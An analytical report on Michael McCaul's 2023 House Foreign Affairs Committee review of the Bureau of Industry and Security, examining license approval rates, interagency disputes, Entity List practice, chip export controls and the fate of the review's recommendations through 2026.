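# Michael McCaul's 2023 review of the Bureau of Industry and Security

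## How the review came about and what it argued

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, controls exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. It writes the rules, decides on licenses and investigates violations. In December 2023 Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a long and very critical review of the bureau's record on China. The review lists 15 problems, each with at least one recommendation. McCaul and his Democratic opponents agreed that China was a serious threat but disagreed about whether BIS had the wrong instincts or simply too few people and too little money.

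BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and implements that law through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department controls weapons themselves under a separate list.

### How an export gets its license

A California company that wants to sell a chipmaking machine to a factory in Shanghai must first classify it. The company looks for the machine on the Commerce Control List, where BIS describes items by their technical characteristics and gives each entry a number and one or more reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology or crime control. If the machine matches no entry, it is classified as "EAR99", which means it is still subject to the regulations but can go to most buyers without a license. An EAR99 product can be quite advanced, because the label means only that the item is not on the list. If unsure, the company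 can ask BIS for a formal ruling, called a commodity classification.

The next question is whether this sale needs a license, which depends on the country, the buyer and the use as well as on whether the item is on the Commerce Control List. Many listed items can go to a given destination with no license, or under a license exception, which is a standing permission for certain kinds of shipment. The Entity List names foreign companies and bodies that the US government judges to be acting against American security or foreign policy, or at significant risk of doing so. If the Shanghai factory is on it, the seller may need a license even for EAR99 goods that could be sold to the factory next door without one. Officials then often review the application under a "presumption of denial", meaning that they will normally refuse it. For some companies on the Entity List, that presumption covers only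 certain products.

If the sale needs a license, the company applies to BIS, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review the application and recommend an answer. BIS can also look into the buyer before it decides. If the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee, which consists of career officials from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and is chaired by a BIS employee. A department that loses there can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to a panel of cabinet members, and finally to the President. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee review, BIS handled more than 41,000 applications in fiscal year 2021.

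An export license usually sets conditions on who will use the machine and for what. BIS can try to verify compliance later by inspecting the machine abroad, which is called an end-use check, but it mostly relies on the buyer's word. McCaul's criticism of the bureau starts with this reliance on buyers.

### A 90-day review that took most of a year

The House Foreign Affairs Committee oversees BIS, and ECRA entitles its chair and senior minority member to licensing information on request. McCaul was the senior minority member until the end of 2022 and had been requesting such information since 2020. At an Atlantic Council event on October 3, 2022, he promised to conduct a 90-day review of the bureau if he became chairman, "because they've never had any real oversight". Export Compliance Daily's *House Foreign Affairs to Initiate Oversight Review of BIS* reported that the review would study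 whether to move export-control authority to a different agency. Other lawmakers and a bipartisan congressional commission had already suggested moving it to another agency or to a new White House office.

After Republicans won the House, McCaul, the new committee chairman, wrote to Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo on January 13, 2023, to renew his requests and announce the review. He wrote in the letter, *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023), that a principal objective was to determine whether Commerce "should continue to lead implementation of the export control system". The committee released the letter on January 20, so some accounts give that as the launch date. A Commerce spokesperson responded that robust export controls were "a bipartisan priority" (Export Compliance Daily, 2023).

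The committee's staff began with options that ranged from mild ones, such as public reporting requirements, to a transfer of the whole bureau to the Pentagon, according to C4ISRNET's *GOP pushes tougher China dual-use sanctions, cites lax enforcement* (2023). A Republican staff member also talked of a single licensing agency for both dual-use goods and munitions. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had already proposed such a transfer in a bill the year before, which would have put BIS inside the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office for technology transfer.

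Alan Estevez, who led BIS as Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, testified before the full committee on February 28. On May 11 the oversight subcommittee, under Brian Mast of Florida, heard four witnesses from outside the government, including two former senior BIS officials and a former Pentagon official. *House Panel Whips BIS Mule*, in the trade newsletter WTTL, pointed out that the subcommittee had not invited BIS. McCaul published the review on December 7, 2023, nearly eleven months after the letter to Raimondo. Five days later Matthew Axelrod, BIS's head of enforcement, appeared before the same subcommittee for the second part of its inquiry. A later version of the review is dated January 2, 2024.

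The committee's Republican majority staff wrote the review. They interviewed current and former officials, most of them unnamed, and used licensing statistics from BIS. They also relied on the May witnesses, above all Steve Coonen, who had spent nearly 14 years as an analyst at the Defense Technology Security Administration and had published an essay, *Willful Blindness*, the day before the hearing. WTTL's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform* noted how heavily the staff had drawn on Coonen. Some passages have few sources. The one on how deadlines hamper appeals from the Operating Committee, for instance, relies on written answers from a single trade lawyer, Giovanna Cinelli. Cinelli and Coonen know the system well, but the evidence on how BIS officials think comes largely from critics of those officials and from unnamed people whom outsiders cannot question.

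### Promises from China, and a bureau that lives with exporters

The first half of the argument concerns military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology available to its armed forces. The staff wrote that under this policy, any militarily useful technology a private Chinese firm develops or buys can end up with the People's Liberation Army. They quoted Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, who thought this would happen "pretty much no matter what" if officials in Beijing saw a use for the technology.

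The review argued that Chinese law makes the problem worse. A company in China may face a legal demand from its government to hand over American equipment when its US license forbids the transfer. Because the Chinese system is so closed, American officials may never learn which the company obeyed. The staff listed commitments that in their view China had broken, including those on Hong Kong and on the militarization of the South China Sea, and asked, as Coonen had, why the same leaders would honor the conditions on a license. Nazak Nikakhtar, who had run BIS as acting Under Secretary, told them that export controls are "based entirely on trust". The staff concluded that licensing officials should presume that every Chinese entity will divert what it receives.

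Beijing's ability to reach into any company doesn't show that it does so in each case. The Congressional Research Service, which the staff also cited, wrote only that China's approach "may challenge" the ability to tell civilian from military users. The staff's argument therefore depends on how hard it is to detect diversion. Coonen told the May hearing that the United States approves applications unless it has specific indications of diversion, and that such evidence is "extremely difficult to obtain". If inspectors rarely get to look, the absence of known violations shows little, and it becomes reasonable to put the burden of proof on the exporter rather than the government. That seems a strong case for the most dangerous items and a weaker one for the rest. Once the buyer's identity no longer matters, there is little reason to review applications case by case, so the staff recommended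 a "policy of denial", under which BIS would refuse every license to China for items that are on the control list for national security reasons.

The review also explains why BIS had not already drawn that conclusion. The bureau is part of the Commerce Department, whose purpose is to increase exports, and the committee staff believed that BIS had adopted the department's outlook. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, said that BIS "has struggled to reconcile" its security mission with Commerce's aim of promoting exports, most acutely over China. Nikakhtar said more bluntly that BIS saw itself "more as an export promotion agency rather than a national security regulatory body". Numerous current and former officers told the staff much the same. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement of the review, *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report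 of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), included the bureau's place within Commerce in its first key finding.

BIS's location in the Commerce Department explains less than it appears to. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023) reports that at the May hearing Nikakhtar described a department split between enforcement officials, who took a harder line on security, and licensing officials, who were "pro-business". Both groups work for Commerce, so if the licensing officials were lenient, the cause must be something more specific than their department, perhaps their daily dealings with applicants or the rules they apply. The worry about combining trade promotion with export control is also not new. According to AllGov's *Bureau of Industry and Security*, the government took licensing and enforcement out of Commerce's International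 Trade Administration in 1987 and gave them to a separate export administration, the forerunner of BIS.

### The case for the bureau

In February, Estevez had told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that his "north star" was to keep sensitive American technology away from "malign actors" (*Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression*, 2023). He pointed to the sweeping controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools that BIS had issued in October 2022, and to the 160 Chinese parties it had added to the Entity List since President Biden took office, about a quarter of all the Chinese names on it. He also reminded McCaul that licensing was a joint process with Defense, State and Energy. BIS did not respond to a request for comment when the review came out, according to AJOT's *Key Republican slams lax enforcement of China tech trade curbs*.

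McCaul's own comments gave this view some support. He praised the October 2022 chip controls, and in January 2023 he told a reporter that Commerce's leaders were "very security-minded", adding that the department was usually "more industry and not security". On that reading, the fault lay with the permanent institution rather than the people then in charge of it. But the bureau had produced the chip controls under those leaders, so it was at least open to direction from above. The staff conceded this when they credited both the Trump and Biden White Houses with taking a firmer grip on the bureau.

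At the February hearing, Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, called it "wrong" and "disingenuous" to infer bad transactions from total approvals and denials, since companies seldom apply for licenses they know they won't get. He said the government should also want licensing because it showed what was legally going to listed companies. He called for more resources for BIS and offered to work on that with Republicans. Jason Crow of Colorado, the top Democrat on the subcommittee, made a similar argument in May, saying that staffing had "frankly not kept up" with the work Congress had given the bureau. Crow also defended the administration's record, citing the 38-nation coalition behind the export controls on Russia and the hundreds of Chinese entities on US lists.

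Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told that hearing that the bureau needed at least twice its budget. Nikakhtar and Coonen thought money was secondary to a change in how licensing officials judged applications. The two diagnoses are compatible, and McCaul's own announcement of the review described BIS as understaffed, but they lead to different reforms. Hiring more analysts will not change the outcome if the standard of review favors approval, and a stricter standard requires staff who can apply it and identify the real buyers.

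### BIS stays where it is

The review did not answer the question that McCaul had called a principal objective. The staff wrote that the bureau's "current organizational structure and policies no longer work" and asked for major reform, but none of their recommendations would move BIS out of Commerce or merge it with another agency. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the review was not binding and proposed no legislation.

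Congress has not moved the bureau since. In June 2026, Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would leave it in place and give it more funding and new technical advisory committees, according to Bennet (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*. Their bill is closer to what Meeks and Wolf had asked for than to the Banks bill.

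Estevez has since resigned, the Senate confirmed Jeffrey Kessler as his successor by 54 votes to 45, and Kessler took office on March 13, 2025, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Hon. Jeffrey Kessler*. Mast, who led the May 2023 hearing, has chaired the full committee since January 2025, and Meeks is still the senior Democrat. In his July 2026 testimony before them, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) defined the bureau's mission as safeguarding "the crown jewels of the American economy", by which he meant critical technology and supply chains.

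That same month, some of the suspicion of BIS came from Democrats. When Abby Warren, President Trump's nominee to run the bureau's licensing side, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, Catherine Cortez Masto and Chris Van Hollen pressed her about looser controls on advanced chips and on exports to the United Arab Emirates (IANS, *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls*, 2026). Warren replied that she would go back to the statute, and that controls should address significant security concerns while considering their economic impact. If she reads ECRA correctly, officials would have to weigh commerce against security whichever department they worked in.

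Influence over the rules can also shift without moving the bureau. On November 15, 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Closeness to business troubled Pottinger and Nikakhtar, but Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that Commerce was emphasizing enforcement and talking less with industry. Powers was looking for ways to keep the burden on exporters manageable.

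## License decisions: approval rates and who has the final say

The review's main complaint about licensing was that BIS hardly ever refused a sale to China. The committee staff supported this with percentages and dollar totals from several different groups of transactions, but the case looks weaker once each figure has its proper denominator. They also complained that BIS could overrule the other agencies, which it could, but it did so in only about twenty cases a year.

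### What the percentages count

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, nearly 98% of the Commerce Control List items exported to China in 2020 went without a license. Licensing officers did not review those exports, so the figure reflects the rules rather than their judgment. When a license was required, BIS approved nearly 90% of applications for listed items in 2021. For technology listed for national security reasons, the approval rate was above 95% as of August 2021. But the committee's staff also noted that the regulations set a "general policy of approval" for such items when the Chinese buyer claimed to be civilian, so officers who approved those applications were following the regulations.

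The staff's other figures are for licenses to supply companies on the Entity List, which one would expect BIS to refuse more often. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved licenses worth $60 billion for suppliers of Huawei, the telecommunications company, and $40 billion for suppliers of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. From January to March 2022, it approved licenses worth more than $23 billion for suppliers of listed Chinese companies and denied 8% of the applications. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023), McCaul called the $23 billion "absolutely astounding" and said that Estevez had the authority to start denying licenses.

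At the hearing on February 28, 2023, McCaul asked Estevez how these numbers fit his assurance that BIS was doing everything in its power to keep sensitive technology from China's military. Estevez answered that "the entity list is not a blanket embargo". For Huawei, BIS was still applying a Trump administration policy that allowed sales below the level of 5G and cloud computing. SMIC had since come under the October 2022 chip controls, and Estevez told another member that it could not buy equipment for making chips smaller than 14 nanometers, according to The Washington Times (2023). He said all of this was "under assessment". Estevez didn't dispute the figures but defended the approvals as following existing policy. That doesn't explain why the Huawei policy was still in place two years into the Biden administration.

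Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of licensing at BIS, gave broader numbers on December 12, 2023, in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2023). She reported that BIS and the other agencies reviewed 5,064 applications for China in 2022 and denied or returned about 26% of them. China applications took an average of 90 days, compared with 43 days for other destinations.

Kendler's 26% is much higher than the review's 8% partly because BIS returns some applications "without action". It does this when it can't correct serious defects in an application. The exporter gets no license but can apply again. In the first quarter of 2022, BIS decided 242 applications involving listed Chinese companies. The South China Morning Post reported that BIS denied 19 and returned 31, which leaves 192 approvals. So BIS denied 8% but approved only 79%. Without the returned applications,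 the approval rate is 91%.

PYMNTS reported that BIS approved 69% of applications to supply Huawei in the six months to April 2021, and more than 90% of those to supply SMIC. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, later told the House that BIS had denied less than 2% of applications in that period. If both figures are right, nearly a third of the Huawei applications weren't approved, but hardly any of those counted as denials. Some of those exporters may have fixed their paperwork and succeeded later. BIS complained that the aggregate data don't show how many never tried again.

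Over a longer period, the approval rate was also closer to Kendler's number. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) lists 24,048 applications for China in fiscal years 2018 to 2022 and 17,801 approvals, or about 74%. This rate is approximate because the approvals include some for Hong Kong and some for several countries at once. It is still high, but the staff's phrase "almost never denies" gives the wrong impression of an exporter's chances.

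### The sales that nobody applies for

Kendler repeated Meeks's objection that companies rarely apply for licenses they expect BIS to refuse. BIS publishes its review policy for each company on the Entity List, so exporters can often guess whether it will grant a license.

The approval rate can be much higher than the share of proposed sales BIS would allow, because firms may not apply when they expect a refusal. Suppose American firms are considering 1,000 sales to China and BIS would refuse half of them. If the firms foresee 450 of the 500 refusals and don't apply, BIS receives 550 applications and approves 500, or 91%. A far more lenient bureau that would refuse only 90 of the 1,000 sales would also approve 91% if firms applied for all of them. The staff therefore can't infer from the approval rate alone that BIS is lax, though the example doesn't show that BIS is strict either.

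Kendler offered some evidence that firms hold back from applying: applications for China fell by 26.2% between 2021 and 2022. Another possible explanation is that many exporters already had the license they needed, since BIS licenses are generally valid for four years and 2021 was a peak year for applications involving listed companies.

Coonen, the former Pentagon analyst, resigned in 2021 in protest at what he called BIS's "willful blindness", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Completely Failing' to Stop Sensitive Tech Exports to China* (2023). He had already answered this self-selection argument in July 2023, in *Emerging Technology and the Failure of US Export Control Policies*. He agreed that nobody applies to export a "moon-based death laser", but he thought the high approval rate came from precedent. Once BIS approves one sale of a technology, officials find it next to impossible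 to refuse the next, and exporters then apply for something slightly more capable. Companies had told Pentagon licensing officials that if they shouldn't export something, the government could deny the license.

Coonen's account is compatible with self-selection. Exporters who study past approvals will be good at predicting new ones, and the approval rate will be high whether or not those approvals were wise. Judging BIS's decisions therefore requires knowing which items it approved and for whom. Coonen pointed to American components in the Chinese spy balloon of early 2023 and to American software that helped China's hypersonic weapons program. But he also said that much of that software needed no license, so it is poor evidence about how BIS decides applications.

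The Inspector General's auditors reviewed a random sample of 76 of the 17,801 approvals and found none that broke the regulations. This is good evidence that officers follow procedure and counts against the idea that they approve applications without proper review. It is much weaker evidence that the approvals were safe. To check the end use, for example, the auditors compared the applicant's description with how industry generally uses the item, but did not establish what happened to the item in China. And if the regulations favor approval for civilian buyers, an officer can follow them and still produce the result that Coonen objected to.

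Since October 2022, American companies have not needed a license to share controlled chip technology with Chinese nationals working in the United States. BIS relied partly on the companies to prevent leaks, and senior officials told the auditors that BIS had no program to assess whether the companies' safeguards worked. The auditors' only recommendation concerned this sharing, and after some hesitation BIS agreed to do more.

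### What a $60 billion license is worth

The dollar totals are even harder to interpret than the percentages. A license value is the exporter's estimate of what it may sell over the life of the license, and BIS says exporters leave a substantial number of licenses partly unused. In March 2023, at Meeks's request, BIS published a commentary on McCaul's data, *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023). According to the commentary, a sale needs a license even if the listed company is only an intermediary and never keeps the goods.

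The rules on Huawei raised the totals further. In August 2020 BIS extended its controls to foreign-made products destined for Huawei if they were made with certain American technology, software or equipment. Exporters then had to seek licenses for mass-market consumer goods that BIS had never regulated. The staff's figures for Huawei and SMIC cover a six-month period that began three months after this change. When the committee first released those figures in 2021, BIS called them "an arbitrary snapshot in time", as BNN Bloomberg reported, and that description was largely right.

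*Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in July 2024, contains the fullest data. From 2018 to 2023, BIS and the other agencies reviewed 3,934 applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List. They approved 2,641, worth about $335 billion, and denied, revoked or returned 1,293, worth $545 billion. The approval rate was therefore 67% by number and 38% by value. The 38% figure makes BIS look better, but it is as doubtful as McCaul's dollar totals because it also relies on exporters' estimates, which are no more reliable for applications that BIS turns down. Nearly a third of the $335 billion came from the six months that the staff chose.

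According to the review, the United States exported $1.5 billion of items on the control list to China under license in 2021, about 1% of all American exports to the country. In the same year, BIS approved $222 billion in licenses involving listed Chinese companies. The two figures cover different goods, because many of the approvals were for foreign-made products or for items not on the control list. Even so, the license totals greatly overstate how much American technology reaches China.

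BIS also maintained that most of the approved goods were harmless. Its 2024 examples included office furniture, exercise equipment and touchscreen sensors for Huawei, and parts for tumor treatments at a Sichuan University hospital. Officials chose those examples, and furniture was not typical. Tech Wire Asia, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that 115 of the 192 licenses from early 2022 covered controlled technology, though that doesn't make the goods dangerous. The staff made a similar point about EAR99 items, which BIS tends to describe as low technology. In that same quarter, BIS denied EAR99 items more often than any other category for listed Chinese companies.

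### When the agencies disagree

The staff doubted that review by Defense, State and Energy meant much, because BIS has more power when the agencies disagree. On the Operating Committee, the departments' representatives only advise the chair, a BIS official who makes the decision. Commerce also has its own representative, and the chair can side with Commerce against the other three. ECRA provides for majority votes only on commercial communications satellites and the hottest parts of jet engines. The staff guessed that this was because those items used to be on the State Department's munitions list.

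A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries decide by majority vote. BIS chairs that committee too, but has only one vote. The cabinet-level review board above it also decides by majority vote. So three departments that agree can outvote BIS, provided one of them appeals in time. The staff argued that the deadline is too short for the paperwork an appeal requires.

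They printed three years of figures from BIS:

| Fiscal year | Cases at the Operating Committee | Decisions without consensus | Approvals among these | Decisions against the majority | Appeals to the Advisory Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 336 | 112 | 66 | 18 | 17 |
| 2018 | 326 | 121 | 66 | 19 | 26 |
| 2019 | 380 | 179 | 123 | 23 | 18 |

The staff emphasized that decisions without consensus had risen by 60%. Decisions against the majority also rose, from 18 to 23, but fell from 16% to 13% of the disputed decisions, which suggests that the chair was not becoming more willing to override the other agencies. The figures don't separate China from other destinations, or show how often the chair approved a sale the majority wanted to stop and how often the chair stopped one the majority wanted to approve.

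Approvals in disputed cases nearly doubled between 2017 and 2019, from 66 to 123, while denials rose only from 46 to 47. This seems more significant than the previous change in the table, but the staff passed over it. The agencies were disagreeing more often, and the additional disagreements mostly ended with a license. In 2019 there were fewer appeals than decisions against the majority, so at least five times a majority lost and didn't appeal. Perhaps they ran out of time, as the staff believed, or didn't think the case was worth an assistant secretary's attention.

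In fiscal year 2021, under 1% of license applications reached the Operating Committee. Majority voting would reverse perhaps twenty decisions a year, too few to noticeably change the approval rate. The best argument for majority voting is Coonen's point about precedent, since a single disputed approval may determine the outcome of many later applications before anyone thinks to object.

### What became of the recommendations

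Majority voting has gone further in Congress than the other licensing recommendations. McCormick's bill, H.R. 6602, would require the Operating Committee to decide by majority vote on exports to Russia and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in December 2023, and the House passed it on March 19, 2024.

*Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process* (2024), the Congressional Record's account of the floor debate, suggests that the two parties supported the House bill for different reasons. McCormick wanted to stop BIS from ignoring the other departments. He misread the review's statistic when he told the House that BIS had ignored everybody else's objections "60 percent of the time". Susan Wild, a Pennsylvania Democrat, liked a clause that lets the chair decide when the agencies split two against two, because she expected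 it to reduce the number of appeals. Coonen had proposed that a tie should mean denial and that agencies should not be able to appeal a majority vote to deny. Under the House bill, BIS would need the support of only one other agency to prevail.

The Senate received the bill the next day and referred it to the Banking Committee, according to the U.S. Congress text of *H.R. 6602* (2024). The bill did not become law. McCormick offered the same text as an amendment to another bill that year. He reintroduced it on March 17, 2026, as *H.R. 7962* (2026), and tried again in June with the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

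The staff also wanted to require BIS to refer applications to the departments whose interests they affect. Their evidence was thin. They cited frustrated officials and wrote only that BIS "appears" not to follow its own regulations, while BIS maintained that all four departments had reviewed every application involving the listed Chinese companies. The officials' complaint about classification was stronger. BIS must ask other agencies whether an item belongs on the control list, but it can disregard their answers, and they cannot appeal. If BIS classifies an item as EAR99, meaning it is not on the list, there may never be a license application to refer.

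The staff also made two recommendations about the Entity List. BIS should apply a presumption of denial to everything that listed companies want to buy, and it should define that phrase, which the regulations use without defining, to mean refusal in essentially every case. Together these changes would make the list an embargo, which Estevez had said it was not. BIS would presumably then refuse the hospital parts for Sichuan University. In July 2024 BIS was still reviewing many Huawei and SMIC applications case by case, although it had revoked eight more Huawei licenses since the start of that year.

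One case that the staff described suggests that a definition is needed. A supplier wanted to send controlled technology to a company listed for its part in the repression in Xinjiang. Commerce and Defense argued that the sale had nothing to do with the reason for the listing. State was worried, but the license was approved despite the presumption of denial. Since Defense sided with Commerce, majority voting might well have made no difference. Coonen also complained that Pentagon leaders did not resist when BIS removed their conditions from licenses.

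The most drastic proposal was a policy of denial for all items that the United States controls for national security reasons. The staff thought the cost to the economy would be negligible because only $1.5 billion in licensed exports was at stake. BIS countered in 2024 that refusing a sale achieves little if China can buy a comparable product elsewhere, and that it may weaken the American firms whose innovation the military depends on. Which side is right depends on the item, and the staff did not examine how many of the items China could get from other suppliers.

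On AI chips, policy has since moved away from denial. In April 2025 the second Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell even the H20 to China, a chip the company had designed to comply with the existing controls. By July the administration had promised to grant the licenses. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 a BIS rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips, including AMD's, subject to conditions such as independent testing in the United States. Majority voting on the Operating Committee would not have prevented this change, because the decision came from the President, who has the final say on any disputed license.

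## Rulemaking: which technologies and companies are controlled

Licensing officers can judge a sale only if a rule requires a license for it. Kendler distinguished the two main kinds of rule that BIS writes at a January 2024 House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, *Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific*. Technology controls depend on an item's performance and can cover every buyer in a country. End-user controls apply to particular companies, mostly through the Entity List. McCaul's staff charged that BIS was late with both and generally acted only after a crisis.

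### Forty-six technologies, none of them "foundational"

Section 1758 of ECRA came out of a compromise. In 2018 Congress considered giving the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of American companies, power over joint ventures abroad as well, but instead told BIS to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies". The House Foreign Affairs Committee staff understood emerging technologies to be new ones that have never been on the Commerce Control List, and foundational technologies to be older ones that BIS once took off the list and may need to put back.

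The staff counted no controls on foundational technologies. Five days after the review came out, Kendler testified that BIS had identified 46 technologies under section 1758 and had controlled 45 of them jointly with other countries. Both statements can be true, because Kendler's total includes both emerging and foundational technologies, and the staff never denied that BIS had controlled some emerging ones.

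In 2022 BIS stopped labeling technologies as emerging or foundational and began calling them all "section 1758 technologies". In a House Foreign Affairs Committee press release, *McCaul on BIS Decision to Change Terminology, Dodge Statutory Responsibility*, McCaul called this an attempt to "obscure oversight". He had a point, since the foundational category is the one that requires BIS to revisit its past decisions. In 2015, for example, BIS lifted controls on selling China certain chipmaking tools, including lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon. That year Beijing published its Made in China 2025 plan, which set market-share targets for Chinese semiconductors. By 2020 Lam Research, a leading American toolmaker, was telling investors that it needed no licenses to sell anything in China.

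BIS restricted chipmaking tools again in October 2022, without calling them foundational. Omitting that label therefore seems a less serious failing than taking seven years to restrict the tools again.

Kendler's figure of 46 is hard to interpret because it gives every technology equal weight. Four of the eight technologies that BIS added in 2022 were marine toxins, and each toxin counts as much as the software for designing the most advanced transistors. The 45 joint controls partly confirm the staff's complaint about speed. They wrote that nearly all the controls on emerging technologies had gone through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on common lists of arms and dual-use goods. That process typically takes several years, by which time a technology is no longer emerging.

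Section 1759 told BIS to review its license requirements in light of military-civil fusion. The staff wrote that this "apparently achieved nothing", because no new controls had followed. That may be true of the formal review, but it is misleading about BIS policy. BIS's justification for the October 2022 chip rules, quoted in *Kevin Wolf Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Oversight and Accountability Subcommittee* (Wolf, 2023), relied heavily on military-civil fusion.

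### Were the chip rules late?

Those rules are the best test of whether BIS merely reacted to events. They required licenses to send China powerful AI chips, parts for supercomputers and tools for making advanced chips. They also limited the help American citizens could give China's most advanced chip factories, and covered many chips made abroad with American technology.

The staff saw the rules as a late reaction. Until October 2022, BIS had no controls on selling China graphics processors, the chips that companies use to train AI. The staff wrote that BIS acted only after American technology had turned up in the development of China's hypersonic weapons, which The Washington Post had reported on in April 2021.

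The rules came late if the aim was to stop hypersonic missiles, but they were early as AI policy, since BIS issued them less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Wolf pointed out that they applied to essentially commercial goods, several stages earlier in the supply chain than export controls usually reach. The staff wanted BIS to control technology before anyone turned it into a weapon, and the bureau had done roughly that for AI.

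BIS then took a year to close the gaps. In October 2023 it added a limit on "performance density", which measures a chip's computing power relative to its size, to cover chips that would fall below the original threshold. It also stopped companies headquartered in China from buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, and it required exporters to give notice before selling certain chips near the limits. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip designed to stay within the new limits. Companies can design chips to fall just below any published threshold, so BIS will probably always have to revise it.

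Kendler cited SMIC's removal of its 14-nanometer process from the services on its website as evidence that the controls worked. But the staff reported that SMIC was already making more advanced 7-nanometer chips, so the website was poor evidence of what its factories could produce.

### One company at a time

Adding a company to the Entity List should be quicker than writing a technology rule. Officials from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy decide by majority vote, and they must cite specific facts against the company. ECRA exempts their decisions from the usual legal challenges. The staff knew of no Chinese company that had successfully challenged a listing in court.

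The staff's main example of delay was YMTC, China's leading state-owned maker of memory chips. McCaul wrote to Raimondo in 2021 asking her to list the company, and later that year he raised it with Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who seemed not to know of it. At another hearing he showed Estevez a YMTC chip from a Huawei phone as proof that YMTC was breaking the controls on Huawei. The staff thought the listing needed "only the stroke of a pen", but the government did not list YMTC until 2022, nearly two years after McCaul's letter by their count.

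It also needed a vote, which only the Commerce Department's chair can call, so Commerce is more to blame for the delay than the other departments. But the two years are counted from the date of McCaul's letter, and the staff did not establish when BIS first had usable evidence.

By January 2024 the Entity List contained 787 entities in China, and the Biden administration had added 303 of them. The staff thought this far too few. They cited a 2021 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the Chinese military. Only 8% of them, or about 22, were on American export control or sanctions lists.

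A listing could also fail to cover most of a company. SenseTime, which sold AI surveillance equipment the Chinese authorities used against Uyghurs, told investors that its listing had caused no "material adverse impact". One of its lawyers had concluded that the restrictions applied only to the subsidiary BIS had named, Beijing SenseTime. After BIS listed Inspur Group, a server manufacturer that did business with the Chinese military, some American suppliers reportedly planned to keep shipping to its subsidiaries unless Commerce told them not to.

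The staff wanted each listing to cover the whole corporate network. They proposed, as a minimum, the 50 percent rule that the Treasury uses for sanctions. If BIS lists company A, which owns 60% of company B and 40% of company C, the rule extends A's restrictions to B but not to C. If another listed company owns 15% of C, the two stakes add up to 55%, so the restrictions apply to C too.

The minimum, a 50 percent rule, would have helped much more with Inspur than with SenseTime because it passes restrictions down from an owner to the companies it owns. Listing Inspur Group would cover any subsidiary it owned at least half of, but listing Beijing SenseTime would not cover its parent or sister companies. The rule also would not cover Honor, another of the staff's examples, because Huawei had sold that business.

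### Acting alone or waiting for allies

Kendler defended the slower approach by arguing that controls work only if other countries with the same technology adopt similar ones. Borrowing a phrase from a former head of BIS, she said that controlling exports unilaterally is like "damming half the river". ECRA describes multilateral controls as the most effective, and *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023) found that Congress had increasingly stressed coordination with allies. BIS therefore had instructions to act early and to coordinate with allies, which are hard to follow at the same time.

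In the fullest version of the argument, Wolf said a control is effective if the buyer can't get the item from anyone, and counterproductive if foreign competitors take over the lost sales and use the money to out-innovate the American firm. He said uncertainty about future rules also does damage because it encourages foreign customers to design American parts out of their products. He did not oppose all unilateral controls, but he thought they lost their effect over time.

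Allies may also lack the legal power to impose the same controls. Wolf noted that Japan and the Netherlands, unlike BIS, could not control items outside the multilateral groups or restrict particular companies on broad security grounds. Their firms could still sell China items that American competitors could not.

The staff replied that Wassenaar could not do this because it works by consensus and Russia is a member. Wassenaar's December 2022 meeting produced "little more than a few grammatical changes", and the staff quoted Wolf's guess that Russia had vetoed everything else. Even when members agree to control an item, each still decides for itself which licenses to grant. The staff preferred agreements among small groups of allies, and pointed to CoCom, the Cold War committee in which any member could block another's export of controlled technology to the Soviet Union.

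Wolf also wanted a new group without Russia, so the disagreement was over what BIS should do until such a group exists. The United States acted before its allies on chips. WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules* reports that Clete Willems, a trade lawyer, complained that Dutch and Japanese companies at first expected the October 2022 rules to help their business in China. The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed in January 2023 to align their controls with the American ones, though in May Wolf was still waiting to see what they would impose. Acting first seems to have worked tolerably well for chips because chipmakers depend so heavily on American technology, but it is a weaker precedent for products that China can easily buy elsewhere.

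The staff wanted similar agreements on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. BIS came close to the staff's model in September 2024, when it imposed controls on quantum computers and some other items but exempted exports to countries with equivalent controls.

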